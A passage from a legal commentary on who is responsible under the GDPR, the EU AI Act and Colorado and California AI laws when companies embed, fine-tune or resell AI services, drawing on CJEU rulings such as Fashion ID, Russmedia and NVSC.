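Inside Privacy's *CJEU Decides the IAB Europe Case* criticises how little the Court required for a shared purpose. It argues that the association's interest in promoting digital advertising, which the Court accepted as enough, is a very abstract purpose, and that other standard-setters may now hesitate to write standards. The blog belongs to Covington, a law firm that acted for IAB Europe, but the objection has some force. Almost every trade body wants its industry to do well, so the purpose test alone would exclude few of them. The limit has to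 come from the means, specifically how closely the standard dictates the handling of personal data.

### A false advertisement

On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian online marketplace owned by Russmedia. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. On appeal, another court treated Russmedia as a mere host that was not liable for its users' content.

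*Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the CJEU's own summary of its *Russmedia* ruling, states that the marketplace operator is a controller of the personal data in the advertisement because only the marketplace made that data public. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) gives further reasons. Russmedia's terms allowed it to use, modify and pass on users' content, so it was not publishing solely for the advertiser. It also allowed anonymous advertisements and set the parameters for distributing them. On this point the Court departed from the opinion of its Advocate General, an independent adviser.

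The duties are heavier than the clothing shop's. Claims about someone's sex life are sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR, even if they are false. Before publishing, the operator must therefore:

- identify advertisements that contain sensitive data;
- check whether the advertiser is the person described;
- if not, refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies.

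It must also take security measures against unlawful copying, though it is not automatically liable when someone copies an advertisement. It cannot rely on the EU's liability exemption for hosts.

Commentators disagree about how far this goes. Korpisaari doubts that a platform with narrower rights over users' content would necessarily be a joint controller. Woods reads the Court's reasons as alternatives, any one of which might suffice. Cisse and O'Connell, in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?* (2026), see little in the judgment to stop the reasoning from applying to ordinary posts on all platforms. In *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026), Hamburg's data protection authority concludes that social media platforms can be controllers if they distribute personal content in their own interest, for instance through rankings that serve their business. But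 it thinks they can't normally be required to check private users' posts in advance without a specific reason.

It is also unsettled whether the ruling applies under the Digital Services Act, which replaced the older host exemption. The Court relied on wording in the old directive that excluded data protection from its scope. The new law is only "without prejudice" to the GDPR, and Woods finds it unclear whether that changes the result. The Hamburg authority expects the same result.

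### How responsibility divides

| Case | What the company did | What it answers for | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirtschaftsakademie, 2018 | Created a fan page and could set criteria for visitor statistics | Facebook's processing of visitors' data for the page | It can't leave data protection duties, such as informing visitors, entirely to Facebook |
| Jehovah's Witnesses, 2018 | Organised and encouraged door-to-door preaching | Its members' notes | The notes must comply with data protection law |
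| Fashion ID, 2019 | Embedded a button | Collection and transmission | Inform visitors and obtain any consent needed |
| IAB Europe, 2024 | Set binding rules for recording consent | The consent record, but not automatically later advertising | GDPR duties for the record, and a €250,000 fine |
| Russmedia, 2025 | Published users' advertisements for its own commercial ends | Publication | Check for sensitive data before publishing, and protect against copying |

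In all five cases the Court asked which operations the company had influenced for its own purposes. It has also said repeatedly that joint responsibility need not be equal, because companies may be involved at different stages and to different degrees. A regulator setting a fine could therefore treat the clothing shop more leniently than Facebook.

The shares of responsibility matter much less to a person who has suffered harm. Under Article 82(4) of the GDPR, controllers that are responsible for damage from the same processing are each liable for all of it, and one that pays can recover the others' shares afterwards. Philips was in a similar position after the coffee machine fire. Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree who does what, but people can exercise their rights against any of them, whatever the agreement says.

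The shop is still liable only for what it influences, so if Facebook misuses data it received through the shop's button, the visitor will normally have to pursue Facebook.

### Can a small website comply?

Before the CJEU ruled in *Fashion ID*, the German court raised the main objection to a duty to inform visitors. The objection was that a website operator doesn't know what a third party will do with the data and so can't explain this to visitors, which means the duty would in practice ban embedding third-party content. Arthur Cox's *The Perils of Plug-ins for Website Operators* raises the same problem.

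The Court narrowed the duty. The shop has to explain only the collection and transmission of data, which it can learn about by asking Facebook or checking what a browser sends. Complying is also fairly easy. A shop can display a plain picture of the button and load Facebook's code only after the visitor agrees, or it can leave the button out.

The shop's notice tells visitors that their IP address is sent to Facebook, but not what Facebook does with it, which most people presumably care about more. Facebook, not the shop, is responsible for that use, but a visitor without an account has no dealings with Facebook in which it could explain it. Limiting the shop's duty in this way makes it feasible, but also weakens visitors' protection.

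The CJEU justifies imposing duties even for slight involvement by pointing to the purpose of the law. It reads "controller" broadly so that people get effective and complete protection. In the fan-page case it added that joint responsibility makes the protection of visitors more complete. It also said that the page operator's responsibility is even greater towards people without a Facebook account, because merely opening the page starts the processing of their data. The argument is strongest on timing, because only the website's operator can ask for consent before the data are sent, and consent obtained later by Facebook would come too late.

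The argument is harder to accept for a small marketplace after *Russmedia*. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* questions whether the duties are proportionate and feasible for small and medium-sized businesses. The clothing shop could comply by removing one button, but a marketplace can't stop publishing advertisements. Korpisaari adds that the Court did not say how much identity checking, screening or protection against copying is enough. She also notes the paradox that a site may have to collect more data about its users to protect other people's privacy.

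The Court still had a good reason to demand checks in advance. Russmedia acted within an hour, but copies remained on sites it did not control. A sensible compromise would vary the checks by section of the site. An operator could examine every advertisement for personal services before publication and leave second-hand bicycles to automatic screening. The judgment calls for "appropriate" measures, which leaves room for this, but small operators can't yet be sure how much checking is enough.

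### An AI feature in place of the button

None of the five judgments concerned AI, so they can be applied to AI features only by analogy. The closest passage, in *Fashion ID*, describes embedding photos, videos and other third-party content. According to that passage, the visitor's browser sends their IP address and technical data to whoever supplies the content. A chat window that runs on an AI vendor's server works in the same way.

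Using a line of code to add a vendor's ready-made chat window to every page does not make the furniture shop a provider under the AI Act. Its position under the GDPR depends on the stage of data processing.

If the chat window contacts the vendor's server whenever a page opens, the vendor receives data about people who never use the chat. If the vendor also uses this data for its own purposes, the shop is in much the same position as Fashion ID and should be a joint controller for collecting and transmitting it. The shop can avoid most of the problem by loading the window only when a customer clicks "chat".

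The shop has far more influence over the chatbot's conversations than Fashion ID had over the "Like" button. The shop decides what the chatbot is for and what it asks customers, much as Wirtschaftsakademie could choose the criteria for its statistics. It could not defend itself by saying that it never reads the transcripts. The conversations also reveal more than an IP address does. A customer who wants a bed for a slipped disc, for example, is disclosing health information, which is sensitive data.

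If the vendor uses the conversations to improve its own products and the shop has no say in it, the limit in *Fashion ID* suggests that the vendor alone is responsible for that stage. The limit applied because the shop in that case could not have determined what Facebook did next. A shop would find this harder to claim if the vendor let it opt out of such use and it declined in return for a lower price.

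The shop and the vendor are joint controllers only if the vendor pursues its own purposes. If the vendor only follows the shop's instructions, it is a processor, and the shop is the sole controller at every stage, so it has more responsibility than Fashion ID had.

The other rulings could reach companies that have no part in running the chat window. For example, a trade association that wrote binding rules for how AI shopping assistants pass customers' preferences to shops, including how long shops may store them, would resemble IAB Europe. A standard that set only the message format probably would not be enough, because the Court referred to detailed rules on storing and passing on the data as well as technical rules.

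*Russmedia* matters most for features that publish what users create. Suppose the shop embeds an image generator to let customers picture a sofa in their living room, and shows the results in a public gallery that it uses for advertising. One user uploads a neighbour's photograph and generates a sexual image of her. Woods thinks the ruling could in principle extend to intimate images published without consent. The shop should not be helped by the image being fake, because the claims in the Romanian advertisement counted as sensitive data even though they were false. The shop would probably be a joint controller for the publication, and deleting the image after a complaint would not be enough if it had no check before publication. If the generator showed each picture only to the customer who made it, the shop would have no duty to check before publication, because it would publish nothing.

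## Feeding customer data to a vendor's AI service

The clothing shop in *Fashion ID* only added a ready-made button to its website. A company that buys an AI service often does more, telling the vendor what the software should ask and do and then sending the vendor customers' data. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on such a service, but it has ruled on a Covid app that a health authority ordered and never bought.

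### The Covid app

In March 2020 Lithuania's health minister told the National Public Health Centre (NVSC) to acquire a system for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. Three days later, someone claiming to represent the centre emailed the company ITSS to say the centre had chosen it to create an app. The centre's director received copies of later emails, and other staff wrote to ITSS about the questions the app would ask. The app's privacy policy named both the centre and ITSS as controllers. The app was available in the Google and Apple stores from early April until 26 May. In total, 3,802 people used it, entering data such as their address, location and personal identification number.

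On 15 May the centre asked ITSS to remove all references to the centre from the app, and in June it ended the procurement for lack of money. The data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000. The centre argued that ITSS was the only controller, while ITSS argued that it was a processor following the centre's instructions.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) in this case, C-683/21 (usually called *NVSC*), applies the test of whether an organisation actually influenced, for its own purposes, why and how the data were processed. The centre appeared to meet this test, subject to the Lithuanian court's findings, because it had commissioned the app to manage the pandemic, expected it to process personal data and helped to decide the app's questions. It made no difference that the centre had no contract, never handled the data, never acquired the app and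 had not authorised its release.

The centre could avoid responsibility only if it had expressly objected before the app was released to the public. Its request of 15 May came almost six weeks after the launch, so the request alone would not have been enough. A client that abandons a software project should object in writing before the developer releases anything.

The judgment also settles several points that matter to anyone buying AI services:

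- Two organisations can be joint controllers without any agreement between them. It is enough that their separate decisions complement each other and each have a tangible effect on the purposes and means.
- Testing software on real people's data counts as processing, so a pilot project is not exempt. Fictitious data are not personal data.
- An authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach, but the managers need not have known about it.
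- An authority can also fine a controller for what its processor did on its behalf, with exceptions for a processor that goes its own way.

*When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools* (Guild, 2024) describes the case as the Grand Chamber's first on responsibility for AI tools' use of personal data. That seems an overstatement, since the judgment never mentions AI and the app, as the Court describes it, was closer to an online questionnaire. But the Court's reasoning does not depend on the technology. A hospital that tells a developer what its chatbot should ask patients has at least as much influence as the Lithuanian centre had.

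### A clinic uses an assistant on patient messages

Suppose a clinic subscribes to an AI assistant that runs on the vendor's servers. The assistant summarises patients' messages and drafts replies, which staff check before sending. The clinic decides why it uses the messages and whose messages go in, so it is the controller. The vendor is a processor as long as it handles the messages only on the clinic's behalf.

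According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, the clinic can be the controller even if it had little say over the vendor's standard product and terms. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), a company that stores customer data with a large cloud provider on take-it-or-leave-it terms is still the controller, because it chose that service for its own purposes. Weak bargaining power does not excuse a customer that accepts unlawful terms.

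The EDPB reserves decisions about the "essential means" of processing for the controller: which data to process, whose data, for how long, and who may see it. A processor may choose the hardware, the software and the detailed security measures, so the vendor can probably choose the language model without becoming a controller. But if the vendor insists on keeping every message for five years for its own reasons, it is making a decision reserved for the clinic as controller.

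Article 28(3) of the GDPR requires a written contract under which the vendor must:

- process the messages only on the clinic's documented instructions;
- bind its staff to confidentiality and keep the data secure;
- get the clinic's authorisation before it brings in another processor, such as the company that hosts the model;
- help the clinic to answer patients' requests, report data breaches and assess risks;
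- delete or return the data when the service ends;
- give the clinic the information it needs to check compliance, and allow audits.

Without such a contract, both the clinic and the vendor are in breach of Article 28. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The rule on further processors is easy to break with AI services because vendors often switch models. If the new model runs on another company's servers, that company may be a new processor. The EDPB does not consider updating a list on the vendor's website to be enough. The vendor must actively tell the clinic and give it a chance to object.

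A clinic can also become responsible for data processing by a service it never ordered. If a receptionist pastes patients' messages into a free chatbot from a private account to save time, the clinic is probably still the controller, because the EDPB presumes that employees who process data in the course of an organisation's activities do so under its control. The clinic would have no contract with the chatbot's vendor.

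### The vendor trains its own model on the messages

A year later, the vendor starts training its general model on messages from all its customers. Improving its product is the vendor's own purpose, so Article 28(10) makes it a controller for the training. It is still a processor for the summaries and drafts.

What the clinic answers for depends mainly on what it agreed to. In *NVSC*, the CJEU ruled out fining a controller for a processor's conduct in three situations:

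- the processor used the data for its own purposes;
- it processed the data in a way that was incompatible with the arrangements the controller had set;
- it acted in such a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented.

A clinic whose contract forbids training is therefore fairly safe if it chose the vendor carefully and checked on it from time to time, as Article 28(1) requires.

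The clinic is in a worse position if it accepted terms that allow training, because it is then knowingly passing health data to another controller. It needs a lawful ground for doing so, as well as one of the exceptions to Article 9's ban on using health data. A patient who writes to a doctor about a rash is unlikely to expect a software company to train a model on the message. The exception for a processor's own purposes doesn't help the clinic, because the clinic would be answering for its own decision to hand over the data.

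Joint control is possible too, but a discount in return for the data would not be enough by itself, because the EDPB says that a commercial benefit for both sides does not make them joint controllers. If joint control did arise, it would probably end once the vendor had the messages, as with the "Like" button.

The argument for joint control is stronger if the vendor keeps a shared library of past replies that the assistant searches when it writes a draft. Each clinic adds its own replies and gets better drafts from the other clinics' replies. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which a recruitment agency looks for candidates both in its own database and among the CVs an employer has received. The EDPB treats the agency and the employer as joint controllers for the search, even though they never formally made a decision together.

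Vendors sometimes promise to remove names before training, but this is usually not enough, because data that someone could link to a person by using additional information are still personal data. For example, a message that mentions a rare disease, a village and a date of birth can identify its author without a name.

### The clinic trains a model on its records

The clinic now asks the vendor to fine-tune a model for it on 40,000 old messages and the doctors' replies. The clinic chose the purpose and the records, so it is the controller for this training. The vendor is a processor even if it picks the chips and the training settings. The amount of computation helps decide who provides a model under the AI Act, but it doesn't affect who is the controller or processor.

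Patients sent those messages to get treatment, so the clinic must check whether training is compatible with that purpose and must again find an exception in Article 9. It will probably also need a data protection impact assessment. The vendor can help with the assessment, but the clinic remains responsible for it.

The trained model may itself contain personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish authority had requested, rejects the idea that a model is always anonymous once training is over. Information about people can remain "absorbed" in the parameters and come out again. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

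- that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model, even as a statistical inference;
- that anyone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

An assessment of whether a model is anonymous must consider every method that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. A model designed to reproduce personal data, such as an imitation of one person's voice, can never count as anonymous. Authorities assess other models case by case, looking at what the developer did to limit the personal data in the training set, prevent its extraction and test the model against attacks, and they do not accept a claim of anonymity without evidence.

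The clinic would find this harder to prove than many developers would, because one known attack reveals whether a particular person's data were in the training set. That may be harmless for a model trained on a newspaper archive, but for an addiction clinic's model it reveals that the person was a patient. A clinic would be wise to treat its model as personal data unless it has good evidence to the contrary, and to control access to the model as it does to its patient records.

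An authority that finds the training unlawful can fine the clinic or order it to erase some of the data. If nothing milder would work and the order is proportionate, the authority can order the clinic to erase the whole dataset or the model. It may also consider whether retraining would solve the problem, so the clinic should keep the original model and a record of exactly which messages it used.

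### What the clinic must check about the original model

The clinic fine-tuned a model built by another developer, who may have trained it unlawfully. If the original model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects an organisation that deploys it to make an "appropriate assessment" of whether it was trained unlawfully. The assessment should cover where the training data came from, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. It must be more thorough when the risk to the people in the training data is greater.

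The EDPB is concerned with facts that a buyer "could not ignore", so the clinic does not seem to need to audit billions of web pages. It should search for decisions against the developer, read any published summary of the training content, ask the vendor questions and keep the answers. If it relies on legitimate interest as its lawful ground, it must also weigh any unlawful training in the balancing test. Filters that stop the model from disclosing personal data, and that the clinic can't remove, may count in its favour.

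This is a reasonable compromise. If buyers had no duty to check, a developer could collect data unlawfully and sell the resulting model to customers who faced no consequences. A duty to investigate fully would be unrealistic for a clinic, since even the authorities find this difficult. But the EDPB gives little help with the most common situation, in which people dispute whether training on web data is legal and no authority has ruled on the model. The opinion also does not analyse the rules on sensitive data, which matter most to a clinic.

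If the original model really is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and any earlier breach by the developer does not affect the clinic. The GDPR still applies to the patients' messages that the clinic feeds into the model.

### The clinic offers its assistant to other clinics

Ten other clinics now want to use the fine-tuned assistant. If the first clinic offers it as a hosted service, each of the others is the controller of its own patients' messages. The first clinic is their processor, and its vendor becomes a *sub-processor* (a processor working for another processor). Each of the ten must authorise the vendor, and the first clinic is fully liable to them if the vendor doesn't meet its data protection obligations.

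The first clinic is still the controller for the training it ordered. If its patients' data can be extracted from the model, it is also giving ten outside organisations a way to obtain that data. This may be the clinic's most serious problem, and no contract with the other clinics would solve it. The clinic would need either strong evidence before launch that the model is anonymous or a shared version trained on artificial messages.

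The first clinic could instead send the other clinics a copy of the model to run on their own computers. It would then have no role in their daily use, but they would have to check its training of the model in the same way that it checked the original developer's.

If the first clinic starts to use the other clinics' messages to improve its assistant, it becomes a controller for that use under Article 28(10), as the vendor did. If all eleven clinics instead agree to pool their records and train a model together, they are joint controllers for the project. The EDPB likewise treats research institutes as joint controllers when they feed their data into a shared platform for a joint study.

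### The French and British regulators

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, looks at who initiated an AI system's development. Under its 2024 guidance on AI, a developer that decides to build a system and selects the training data for itself is a controller, while one that builds a system on a customer's behalf can be a processor. University hospitals that train a system for medical images under a common protocol, for example, are joint controllers.

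In 2022 the CNIL also published guidance on processors that want to reuse a client's data. The client must first check that the reuse is compatible with the original purpose, then give written permission for that specific reuse. Blanket permission is not enough, so on this view a standard clause that lets the vendor use messages "to improve our services" would not protect the clinic.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, was more inclined to find joint control in its 2024 consultation on generative AI. It thought developers and the companies that deploy their models often share objectives and influence over the processing, so they are likely to be joint controllers. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* compares the ICO's response to that consultation with the EDPB's opinion, which is not specifically about generative AI.

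The difference would matter from the clinic's first day with the assistant, because patients could exercise their rights directly against the vendor if it were a joint controller. Treating the vendor as a processor seems right if it deletes each message after drafting a reply. The ICO's approach is more convincing for a vendor that stores the messages and studies them to develop its product.

### Separate roles under the AI Act

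None of these roles determines the clinic's role under the AI Act. The EDPB says that the concept of a controller comes mainly from data protection law and should not be prejudged by concepts from other fields. Roles under the AI Act depend on who developed and supplied a system, while roles under the GDPR depend on who decided on each use of the data. The table applies both laws to the clinic and its vendor.

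| Situation | Clinic under the GDPR | Clinic under the AI Act | Vendor under the GDPR | Vendor under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic uses the assistant on messages | Controller | Deployer | Processor | Provider |
| Vendor trains its own model on them | Controller for its own use, and for handing over the messages if it agreed to the training | Deployer | Controller for the training, processor for the rest | Provider |
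| Clinic has a model fine-tuned for its own use | Controller | Probably provider of the modified assistant, if it uses it under its own name | Processor | Provider of the original assistant |
| Clinic offers the result to others | Processor for their messages, controller for its own training | Provider | Sub-processor | Provider of the original assistant |

When the vendor starts training on the messages, its role changes under the GDPR but not under the AI Act. Fine-tuning the model changes the clinic's role only under the AI Act. The ten other clinics are both deployers and controllers.

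A call centre that uses its own AI tool to answer another company's customers can be both a deployer and a processor. If a vendor's software runs entirely on the clinic's computers and the vendor never receives any messages, the vendor is a provider with no GDPR role for those messages.

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act by putting its logo on it, but under the GDPR, the centre's name in the privacy policy in *NVSC* mattered only if the centre had agreed to it, at least implicitly. If the Covid app had been an AI system, the centre might well have been a controller but not a provider, because ITSS released the app without the centre's authorisation.

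Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system that processes personal data must state in its EU declaration of conformity that the system complies with data protection law. The EDPB says that authorities may take this statement into account but that it may not be conclusive. A clinic that buys such a system must therefore still do its own checks. If the clinic is itself the provider, it has to declare compliance, including for training data it may know little about.

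### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes it as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. The AI Act part is already law, but the GDPR part is not.

The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the present definition of personal data, add wording on pseudonymisation and make AI training easier. They still have to negotiate with Parliament. The German news report *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) sums up the position as more AI training and less data protection. In mid-November, an article by Turki (2026) on the same news site, listed under *Digitaler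 Omnibus*, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

Looser rules on AI training might give the clinic's vendor a better justification for using patients' messages, but they would not make the vendor a processor again, because it would still be training for its own purposes.

The Commission and the EDPB are also writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In March, an official said the guidelines would not wait for the amendments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). In the middle of the year, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in its newsletter *A view from Brussels* (2026) that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. No draft appears to have been published by early December.

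## Modifiers under Colorado and California law

Colorado and California have written rules for companies that change someone else's AI. Colorado's 2024 law was based on how a change might affect the people an AI system judges. Before anyone enforced that law, Colorado replaced it with one based on whether the system's use has changed. California's 2025 law on the largest models is based on the total computation that went into a model, whoever supplied that computation.

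### Colorado's 2024 test

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, defines a *developer* as anyone doing business in the state who develops an AI system or "intentionally and substantially modifies" one. The change must be deliberate and result in "any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". Algorithmic discrimination means unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of their age, race, sex, disability or a similar characteristic.

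Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples retrains its hiring system on last year's applications, and its recruiters favoured men that year. The retraining creates a new and foreseeable risk that the system will favour men, so the retailer becomes a developer. If the retraining only narrows an existing gap between men and women, the retailer does not become a developer, because it has created no new risk. Adding a new logo has no effect under the Colorado test. The EU test, at least on CERRE's reading, is less favourable to companies that improve a system.

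The Act has an exception for learning that a company planned in advance. All four of these conditions must hold:

- the high-risk system continues to learn after supply or deployment;
- the change results from that learning;
- the deployer, or a contractor working for it, determined the change in advance when it completed its first impact assessment;
- the system's technical documentation includes the change.

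Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act has a similar exception, but there the provider plans the changes. Colorado required the plan to be in the deployer's own assessment, so a vendor could not protect its customers just by describing yearly retraining in its manual.

The duties concern high-risk systems, which the Act defines as those that make a "consequential decision", or are a substantial factor in one, on matters such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance. A company that became the developer of such a system had to:

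- use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination arising from the system's intended and contracted uses;
- give deployers documents on the training data, the known limitations and the tests for discrimination;
- publish a statement about the systems it had developed or modified, and update it within 90 days of a new modification;
- tell the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of discovering that the system had caused discrimination, or probably had.

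A developer that used the system only in its own business did not have to write the documents. The retailer would therefore have taken on little beyond a duty of reasonable care, which it already had as a deployer. EU law would require the same retailer to complete a conformity assessment of the whole system. A consultancy that retrained the system and sold it to other employers would have had every duty on the list. The original vendor would also have remained a developer, since the Act had no clause releasing it.

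A small company could lose an exemption through a change too minor to make it a developer. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need a risk management programme, an impact assessment or a public statement if they met several conditions, including not training the system on their own data. A furniture shop with 40 employees would have lost the exemption by training its hiring tool on its old applications, even if the training created no new risk and so did not make the shop a developer. The condition makes some sense, because the exemption relied on the vendor's impact assessment, which would no longer describe the shop's version.

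### How Colorado replaced the law

In a special session in August 2025, the Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), which delayed the Act's start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026 and did not change the definition of a modification.

Pressure then came from outside the state. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a presidential executive order singled out the Colorado Act as excessive regulation in December 2025, a large AI developer filed a federal lawsuit in April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened on the developer's side. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Lawmakers introduced a replacement on 1 May and completed its passage on 12 May. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making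 Technology*). Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), repeals and rewrites the 2024 provisions with effect from 1 January 2027. Until then the old text remains law, with duties that began on 30 June 2026, but in practice it has no force. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) reports that Attorney General Phillip Weiser confirmed he would not do so that summer. In *A view from DC*, a column published on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the old Act "never implemented".

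The new law's start date is also somewhat uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, warned in May in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending challenge by xAI could delay the law. The attorney general must also adopt rules on some of its requirements by 1 January. His office filed a draft on 11 August and issued an interim draft on 6 October, but no final version appears to have come out by early December. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The attorney general's office has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

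### Colorado's new test: a change of use

The new law concerns *automated decision-making technology*, which processes personal data and produces output, such as scores or rankings, that helps someone make a decision about a person. The technology is "covered" if it materially influences a consequential decision. A modification now counts only if it is deliberate and materially changes what the technology is used for, judged by its intended purpose, documentation, advertising, configuration or contract. The modifier becomes a developer only if the modification causes the technology to become covered.

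The exception for planned learning has gone. It is no longer needed, because retraining that leaves the use unchanged does not count at all.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Change that makes a company a developer | Creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination | Changes the use, so that the technology becomes covered |
| Retraining for the same use | Counts if it creates such a risk, unless planned in advance | Does not count |
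| Company that changes a system only for itself | Developer, but need not write the documents | Not a developer |
| Original developer after someone else changes the use | Still a developer | No longer a developer |
| Developer's main duty | Reasonable care against discrimination, and documents | Documents and notice of important updates |

Colorado law treats an employer that ranks job applicants with a general chatbot very differently from Article 25 of the EU Act. From December 2027, the employer will be a provider under the EU Act if the vendor had properly excluded hiring as a use. In Colorado it will be a deployer, which must tell applicants about the technology, explain a rejection within 30 days and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. It will not be a developer, because the law excludes a person who "develops and uses" such technology for internal purposes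 without making it available to anyone else. The exclusion does not mention companies that modify a product, but it would be strange to exempt an employer that builds a whole system and not one that adapts a chatbot.

The staffing firm that sells a vendor's hiring system under its own logo is a developer in Colorado because anyone who offers, sells or licenses covered technology is one. The firm would also be a developer if it sold the system under the vendor's name. The vendor remains a developer too. This resembles the reasoning in the Philips coffee machine case, where the brand owner's liability did not end the manufacturer's.

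The definitions can leave a gap when a system is already covered. If the retailer adapts its hiring system to decide promotions, the use has changed and the vendor is no longer a developer (presumably only for the adapted copy, although the text does not say so). The retailer does not become the developer either, because it uses the system internally and the system was already covered. The adapted system then has no developer, so nobody has to write new documents for it. The attorney general's August draft might narrow such gaps, since it would extend obligations to "midstream developers", according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that his office has also asked how to allocate responsibility when deployers rely on tools that outside vendors operate.

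Publishers of open-weight models face little risk under Colorado's 2026 law. It covers the maker of a component only if the maker designed, marketed or contracted the component for covered technology, and it excludes a maker that did not actually know about the integration. Neither the 2026 law nor the 2024 Act has an exception for open-weight systems, though a Colorado General Assembly bill to amend the 2024 Act would have excluded anyone offering such a system from the definition of a developer.

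When a rejected applicant sues for discrimination in Colorado, the court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. A developer is not liable for a use that it did not intend, document, advertise, configure or agree to. Contract terms that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination onto the other are void, unless they protect a compliant developer whose customer went outside the agreed uses. Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes one company responsible before any harm occurs, whereas Colorado now mostly assigns responsibility afterwards.

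### What Colorado's two tests assume

The 2024 test was based on the assumption that a company making a change is well placed to foresee whom it might harm. That is often true of the retailer, which knows its own recruiters and their habits better than the vendor does. But a company had to look for discrimination to find out whether it was a developer at all. A company that had not looked could later have argued that the discrimination was not "reasonably foreseeable", and there would have been no test results to contradict it.

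The 2026 test assumes that risk depends on how a system is used, so the company that chooses a new use should be responsible for it, rather than the vendor that documented the old use. A company can apply this test without statistics, but a system can get worse while its use stays the same. If the retailer's yearly retraining cuts the share of women on its shortlists from 28% to 20%, the system is still a hiring system, and the law requires no new documents or testing. The retailer can still lose a discrimination case, but only if someone notices the drop.

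### California counts all the training

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers catastrophic risk, not hiring. An example of such a risk is a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

A *frontier model* under SB 53 is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The European Commission's one-third test instead compares only the compute added by the modification with the compute used to train the original model.

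Take a model that needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another company fine-tunes it with 1% of that amount, or 1.2 × 10²⁴.

| | EU one-third test | California's count |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | The added compute | Original and added compute together |
| Amount | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.212 × 10²⁶ |
| Threshold | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Result | 33 times below | 21% above |

The modifier would stay below the EU threshold even if it did not know the original figure, because the fixed threshold for systemic-risk models is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In California the 1% makes no difference, because the model was already above the threshold and would still be above it after even a small amount of fine-tuning.

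That makes the modified model a frontier model, but the duties apply to the *frontier developer*. SB 53 defines this as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The fine-tuning company has used 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1% of the threshold, so on the plain meaning of the words it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the Act.

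The narrow reading seems better, though no court appears to have ruled on it. One could argue that a modifier has "used" the whole amount, because the definition refers back to the threshold, which includes the original training. But that stretches the meaning of "used" a good deal, and the cumulative count makes sense without it. The count prevents a company that trains a base model and then uses a lot of computing power on reinforcement learning from treating the two as separate.

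The narrow reading can leave a model just above the threshold without a frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the result has 1.1 × 10²⁶ and is a frontier model. But the original company never trained a frontier model, and the modifier used only a fifth of the required compute. The modifier is also below the EU threshold, which would be 3 × 10²⁵ here.

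### The $500 million condition

SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. The Act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to them. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

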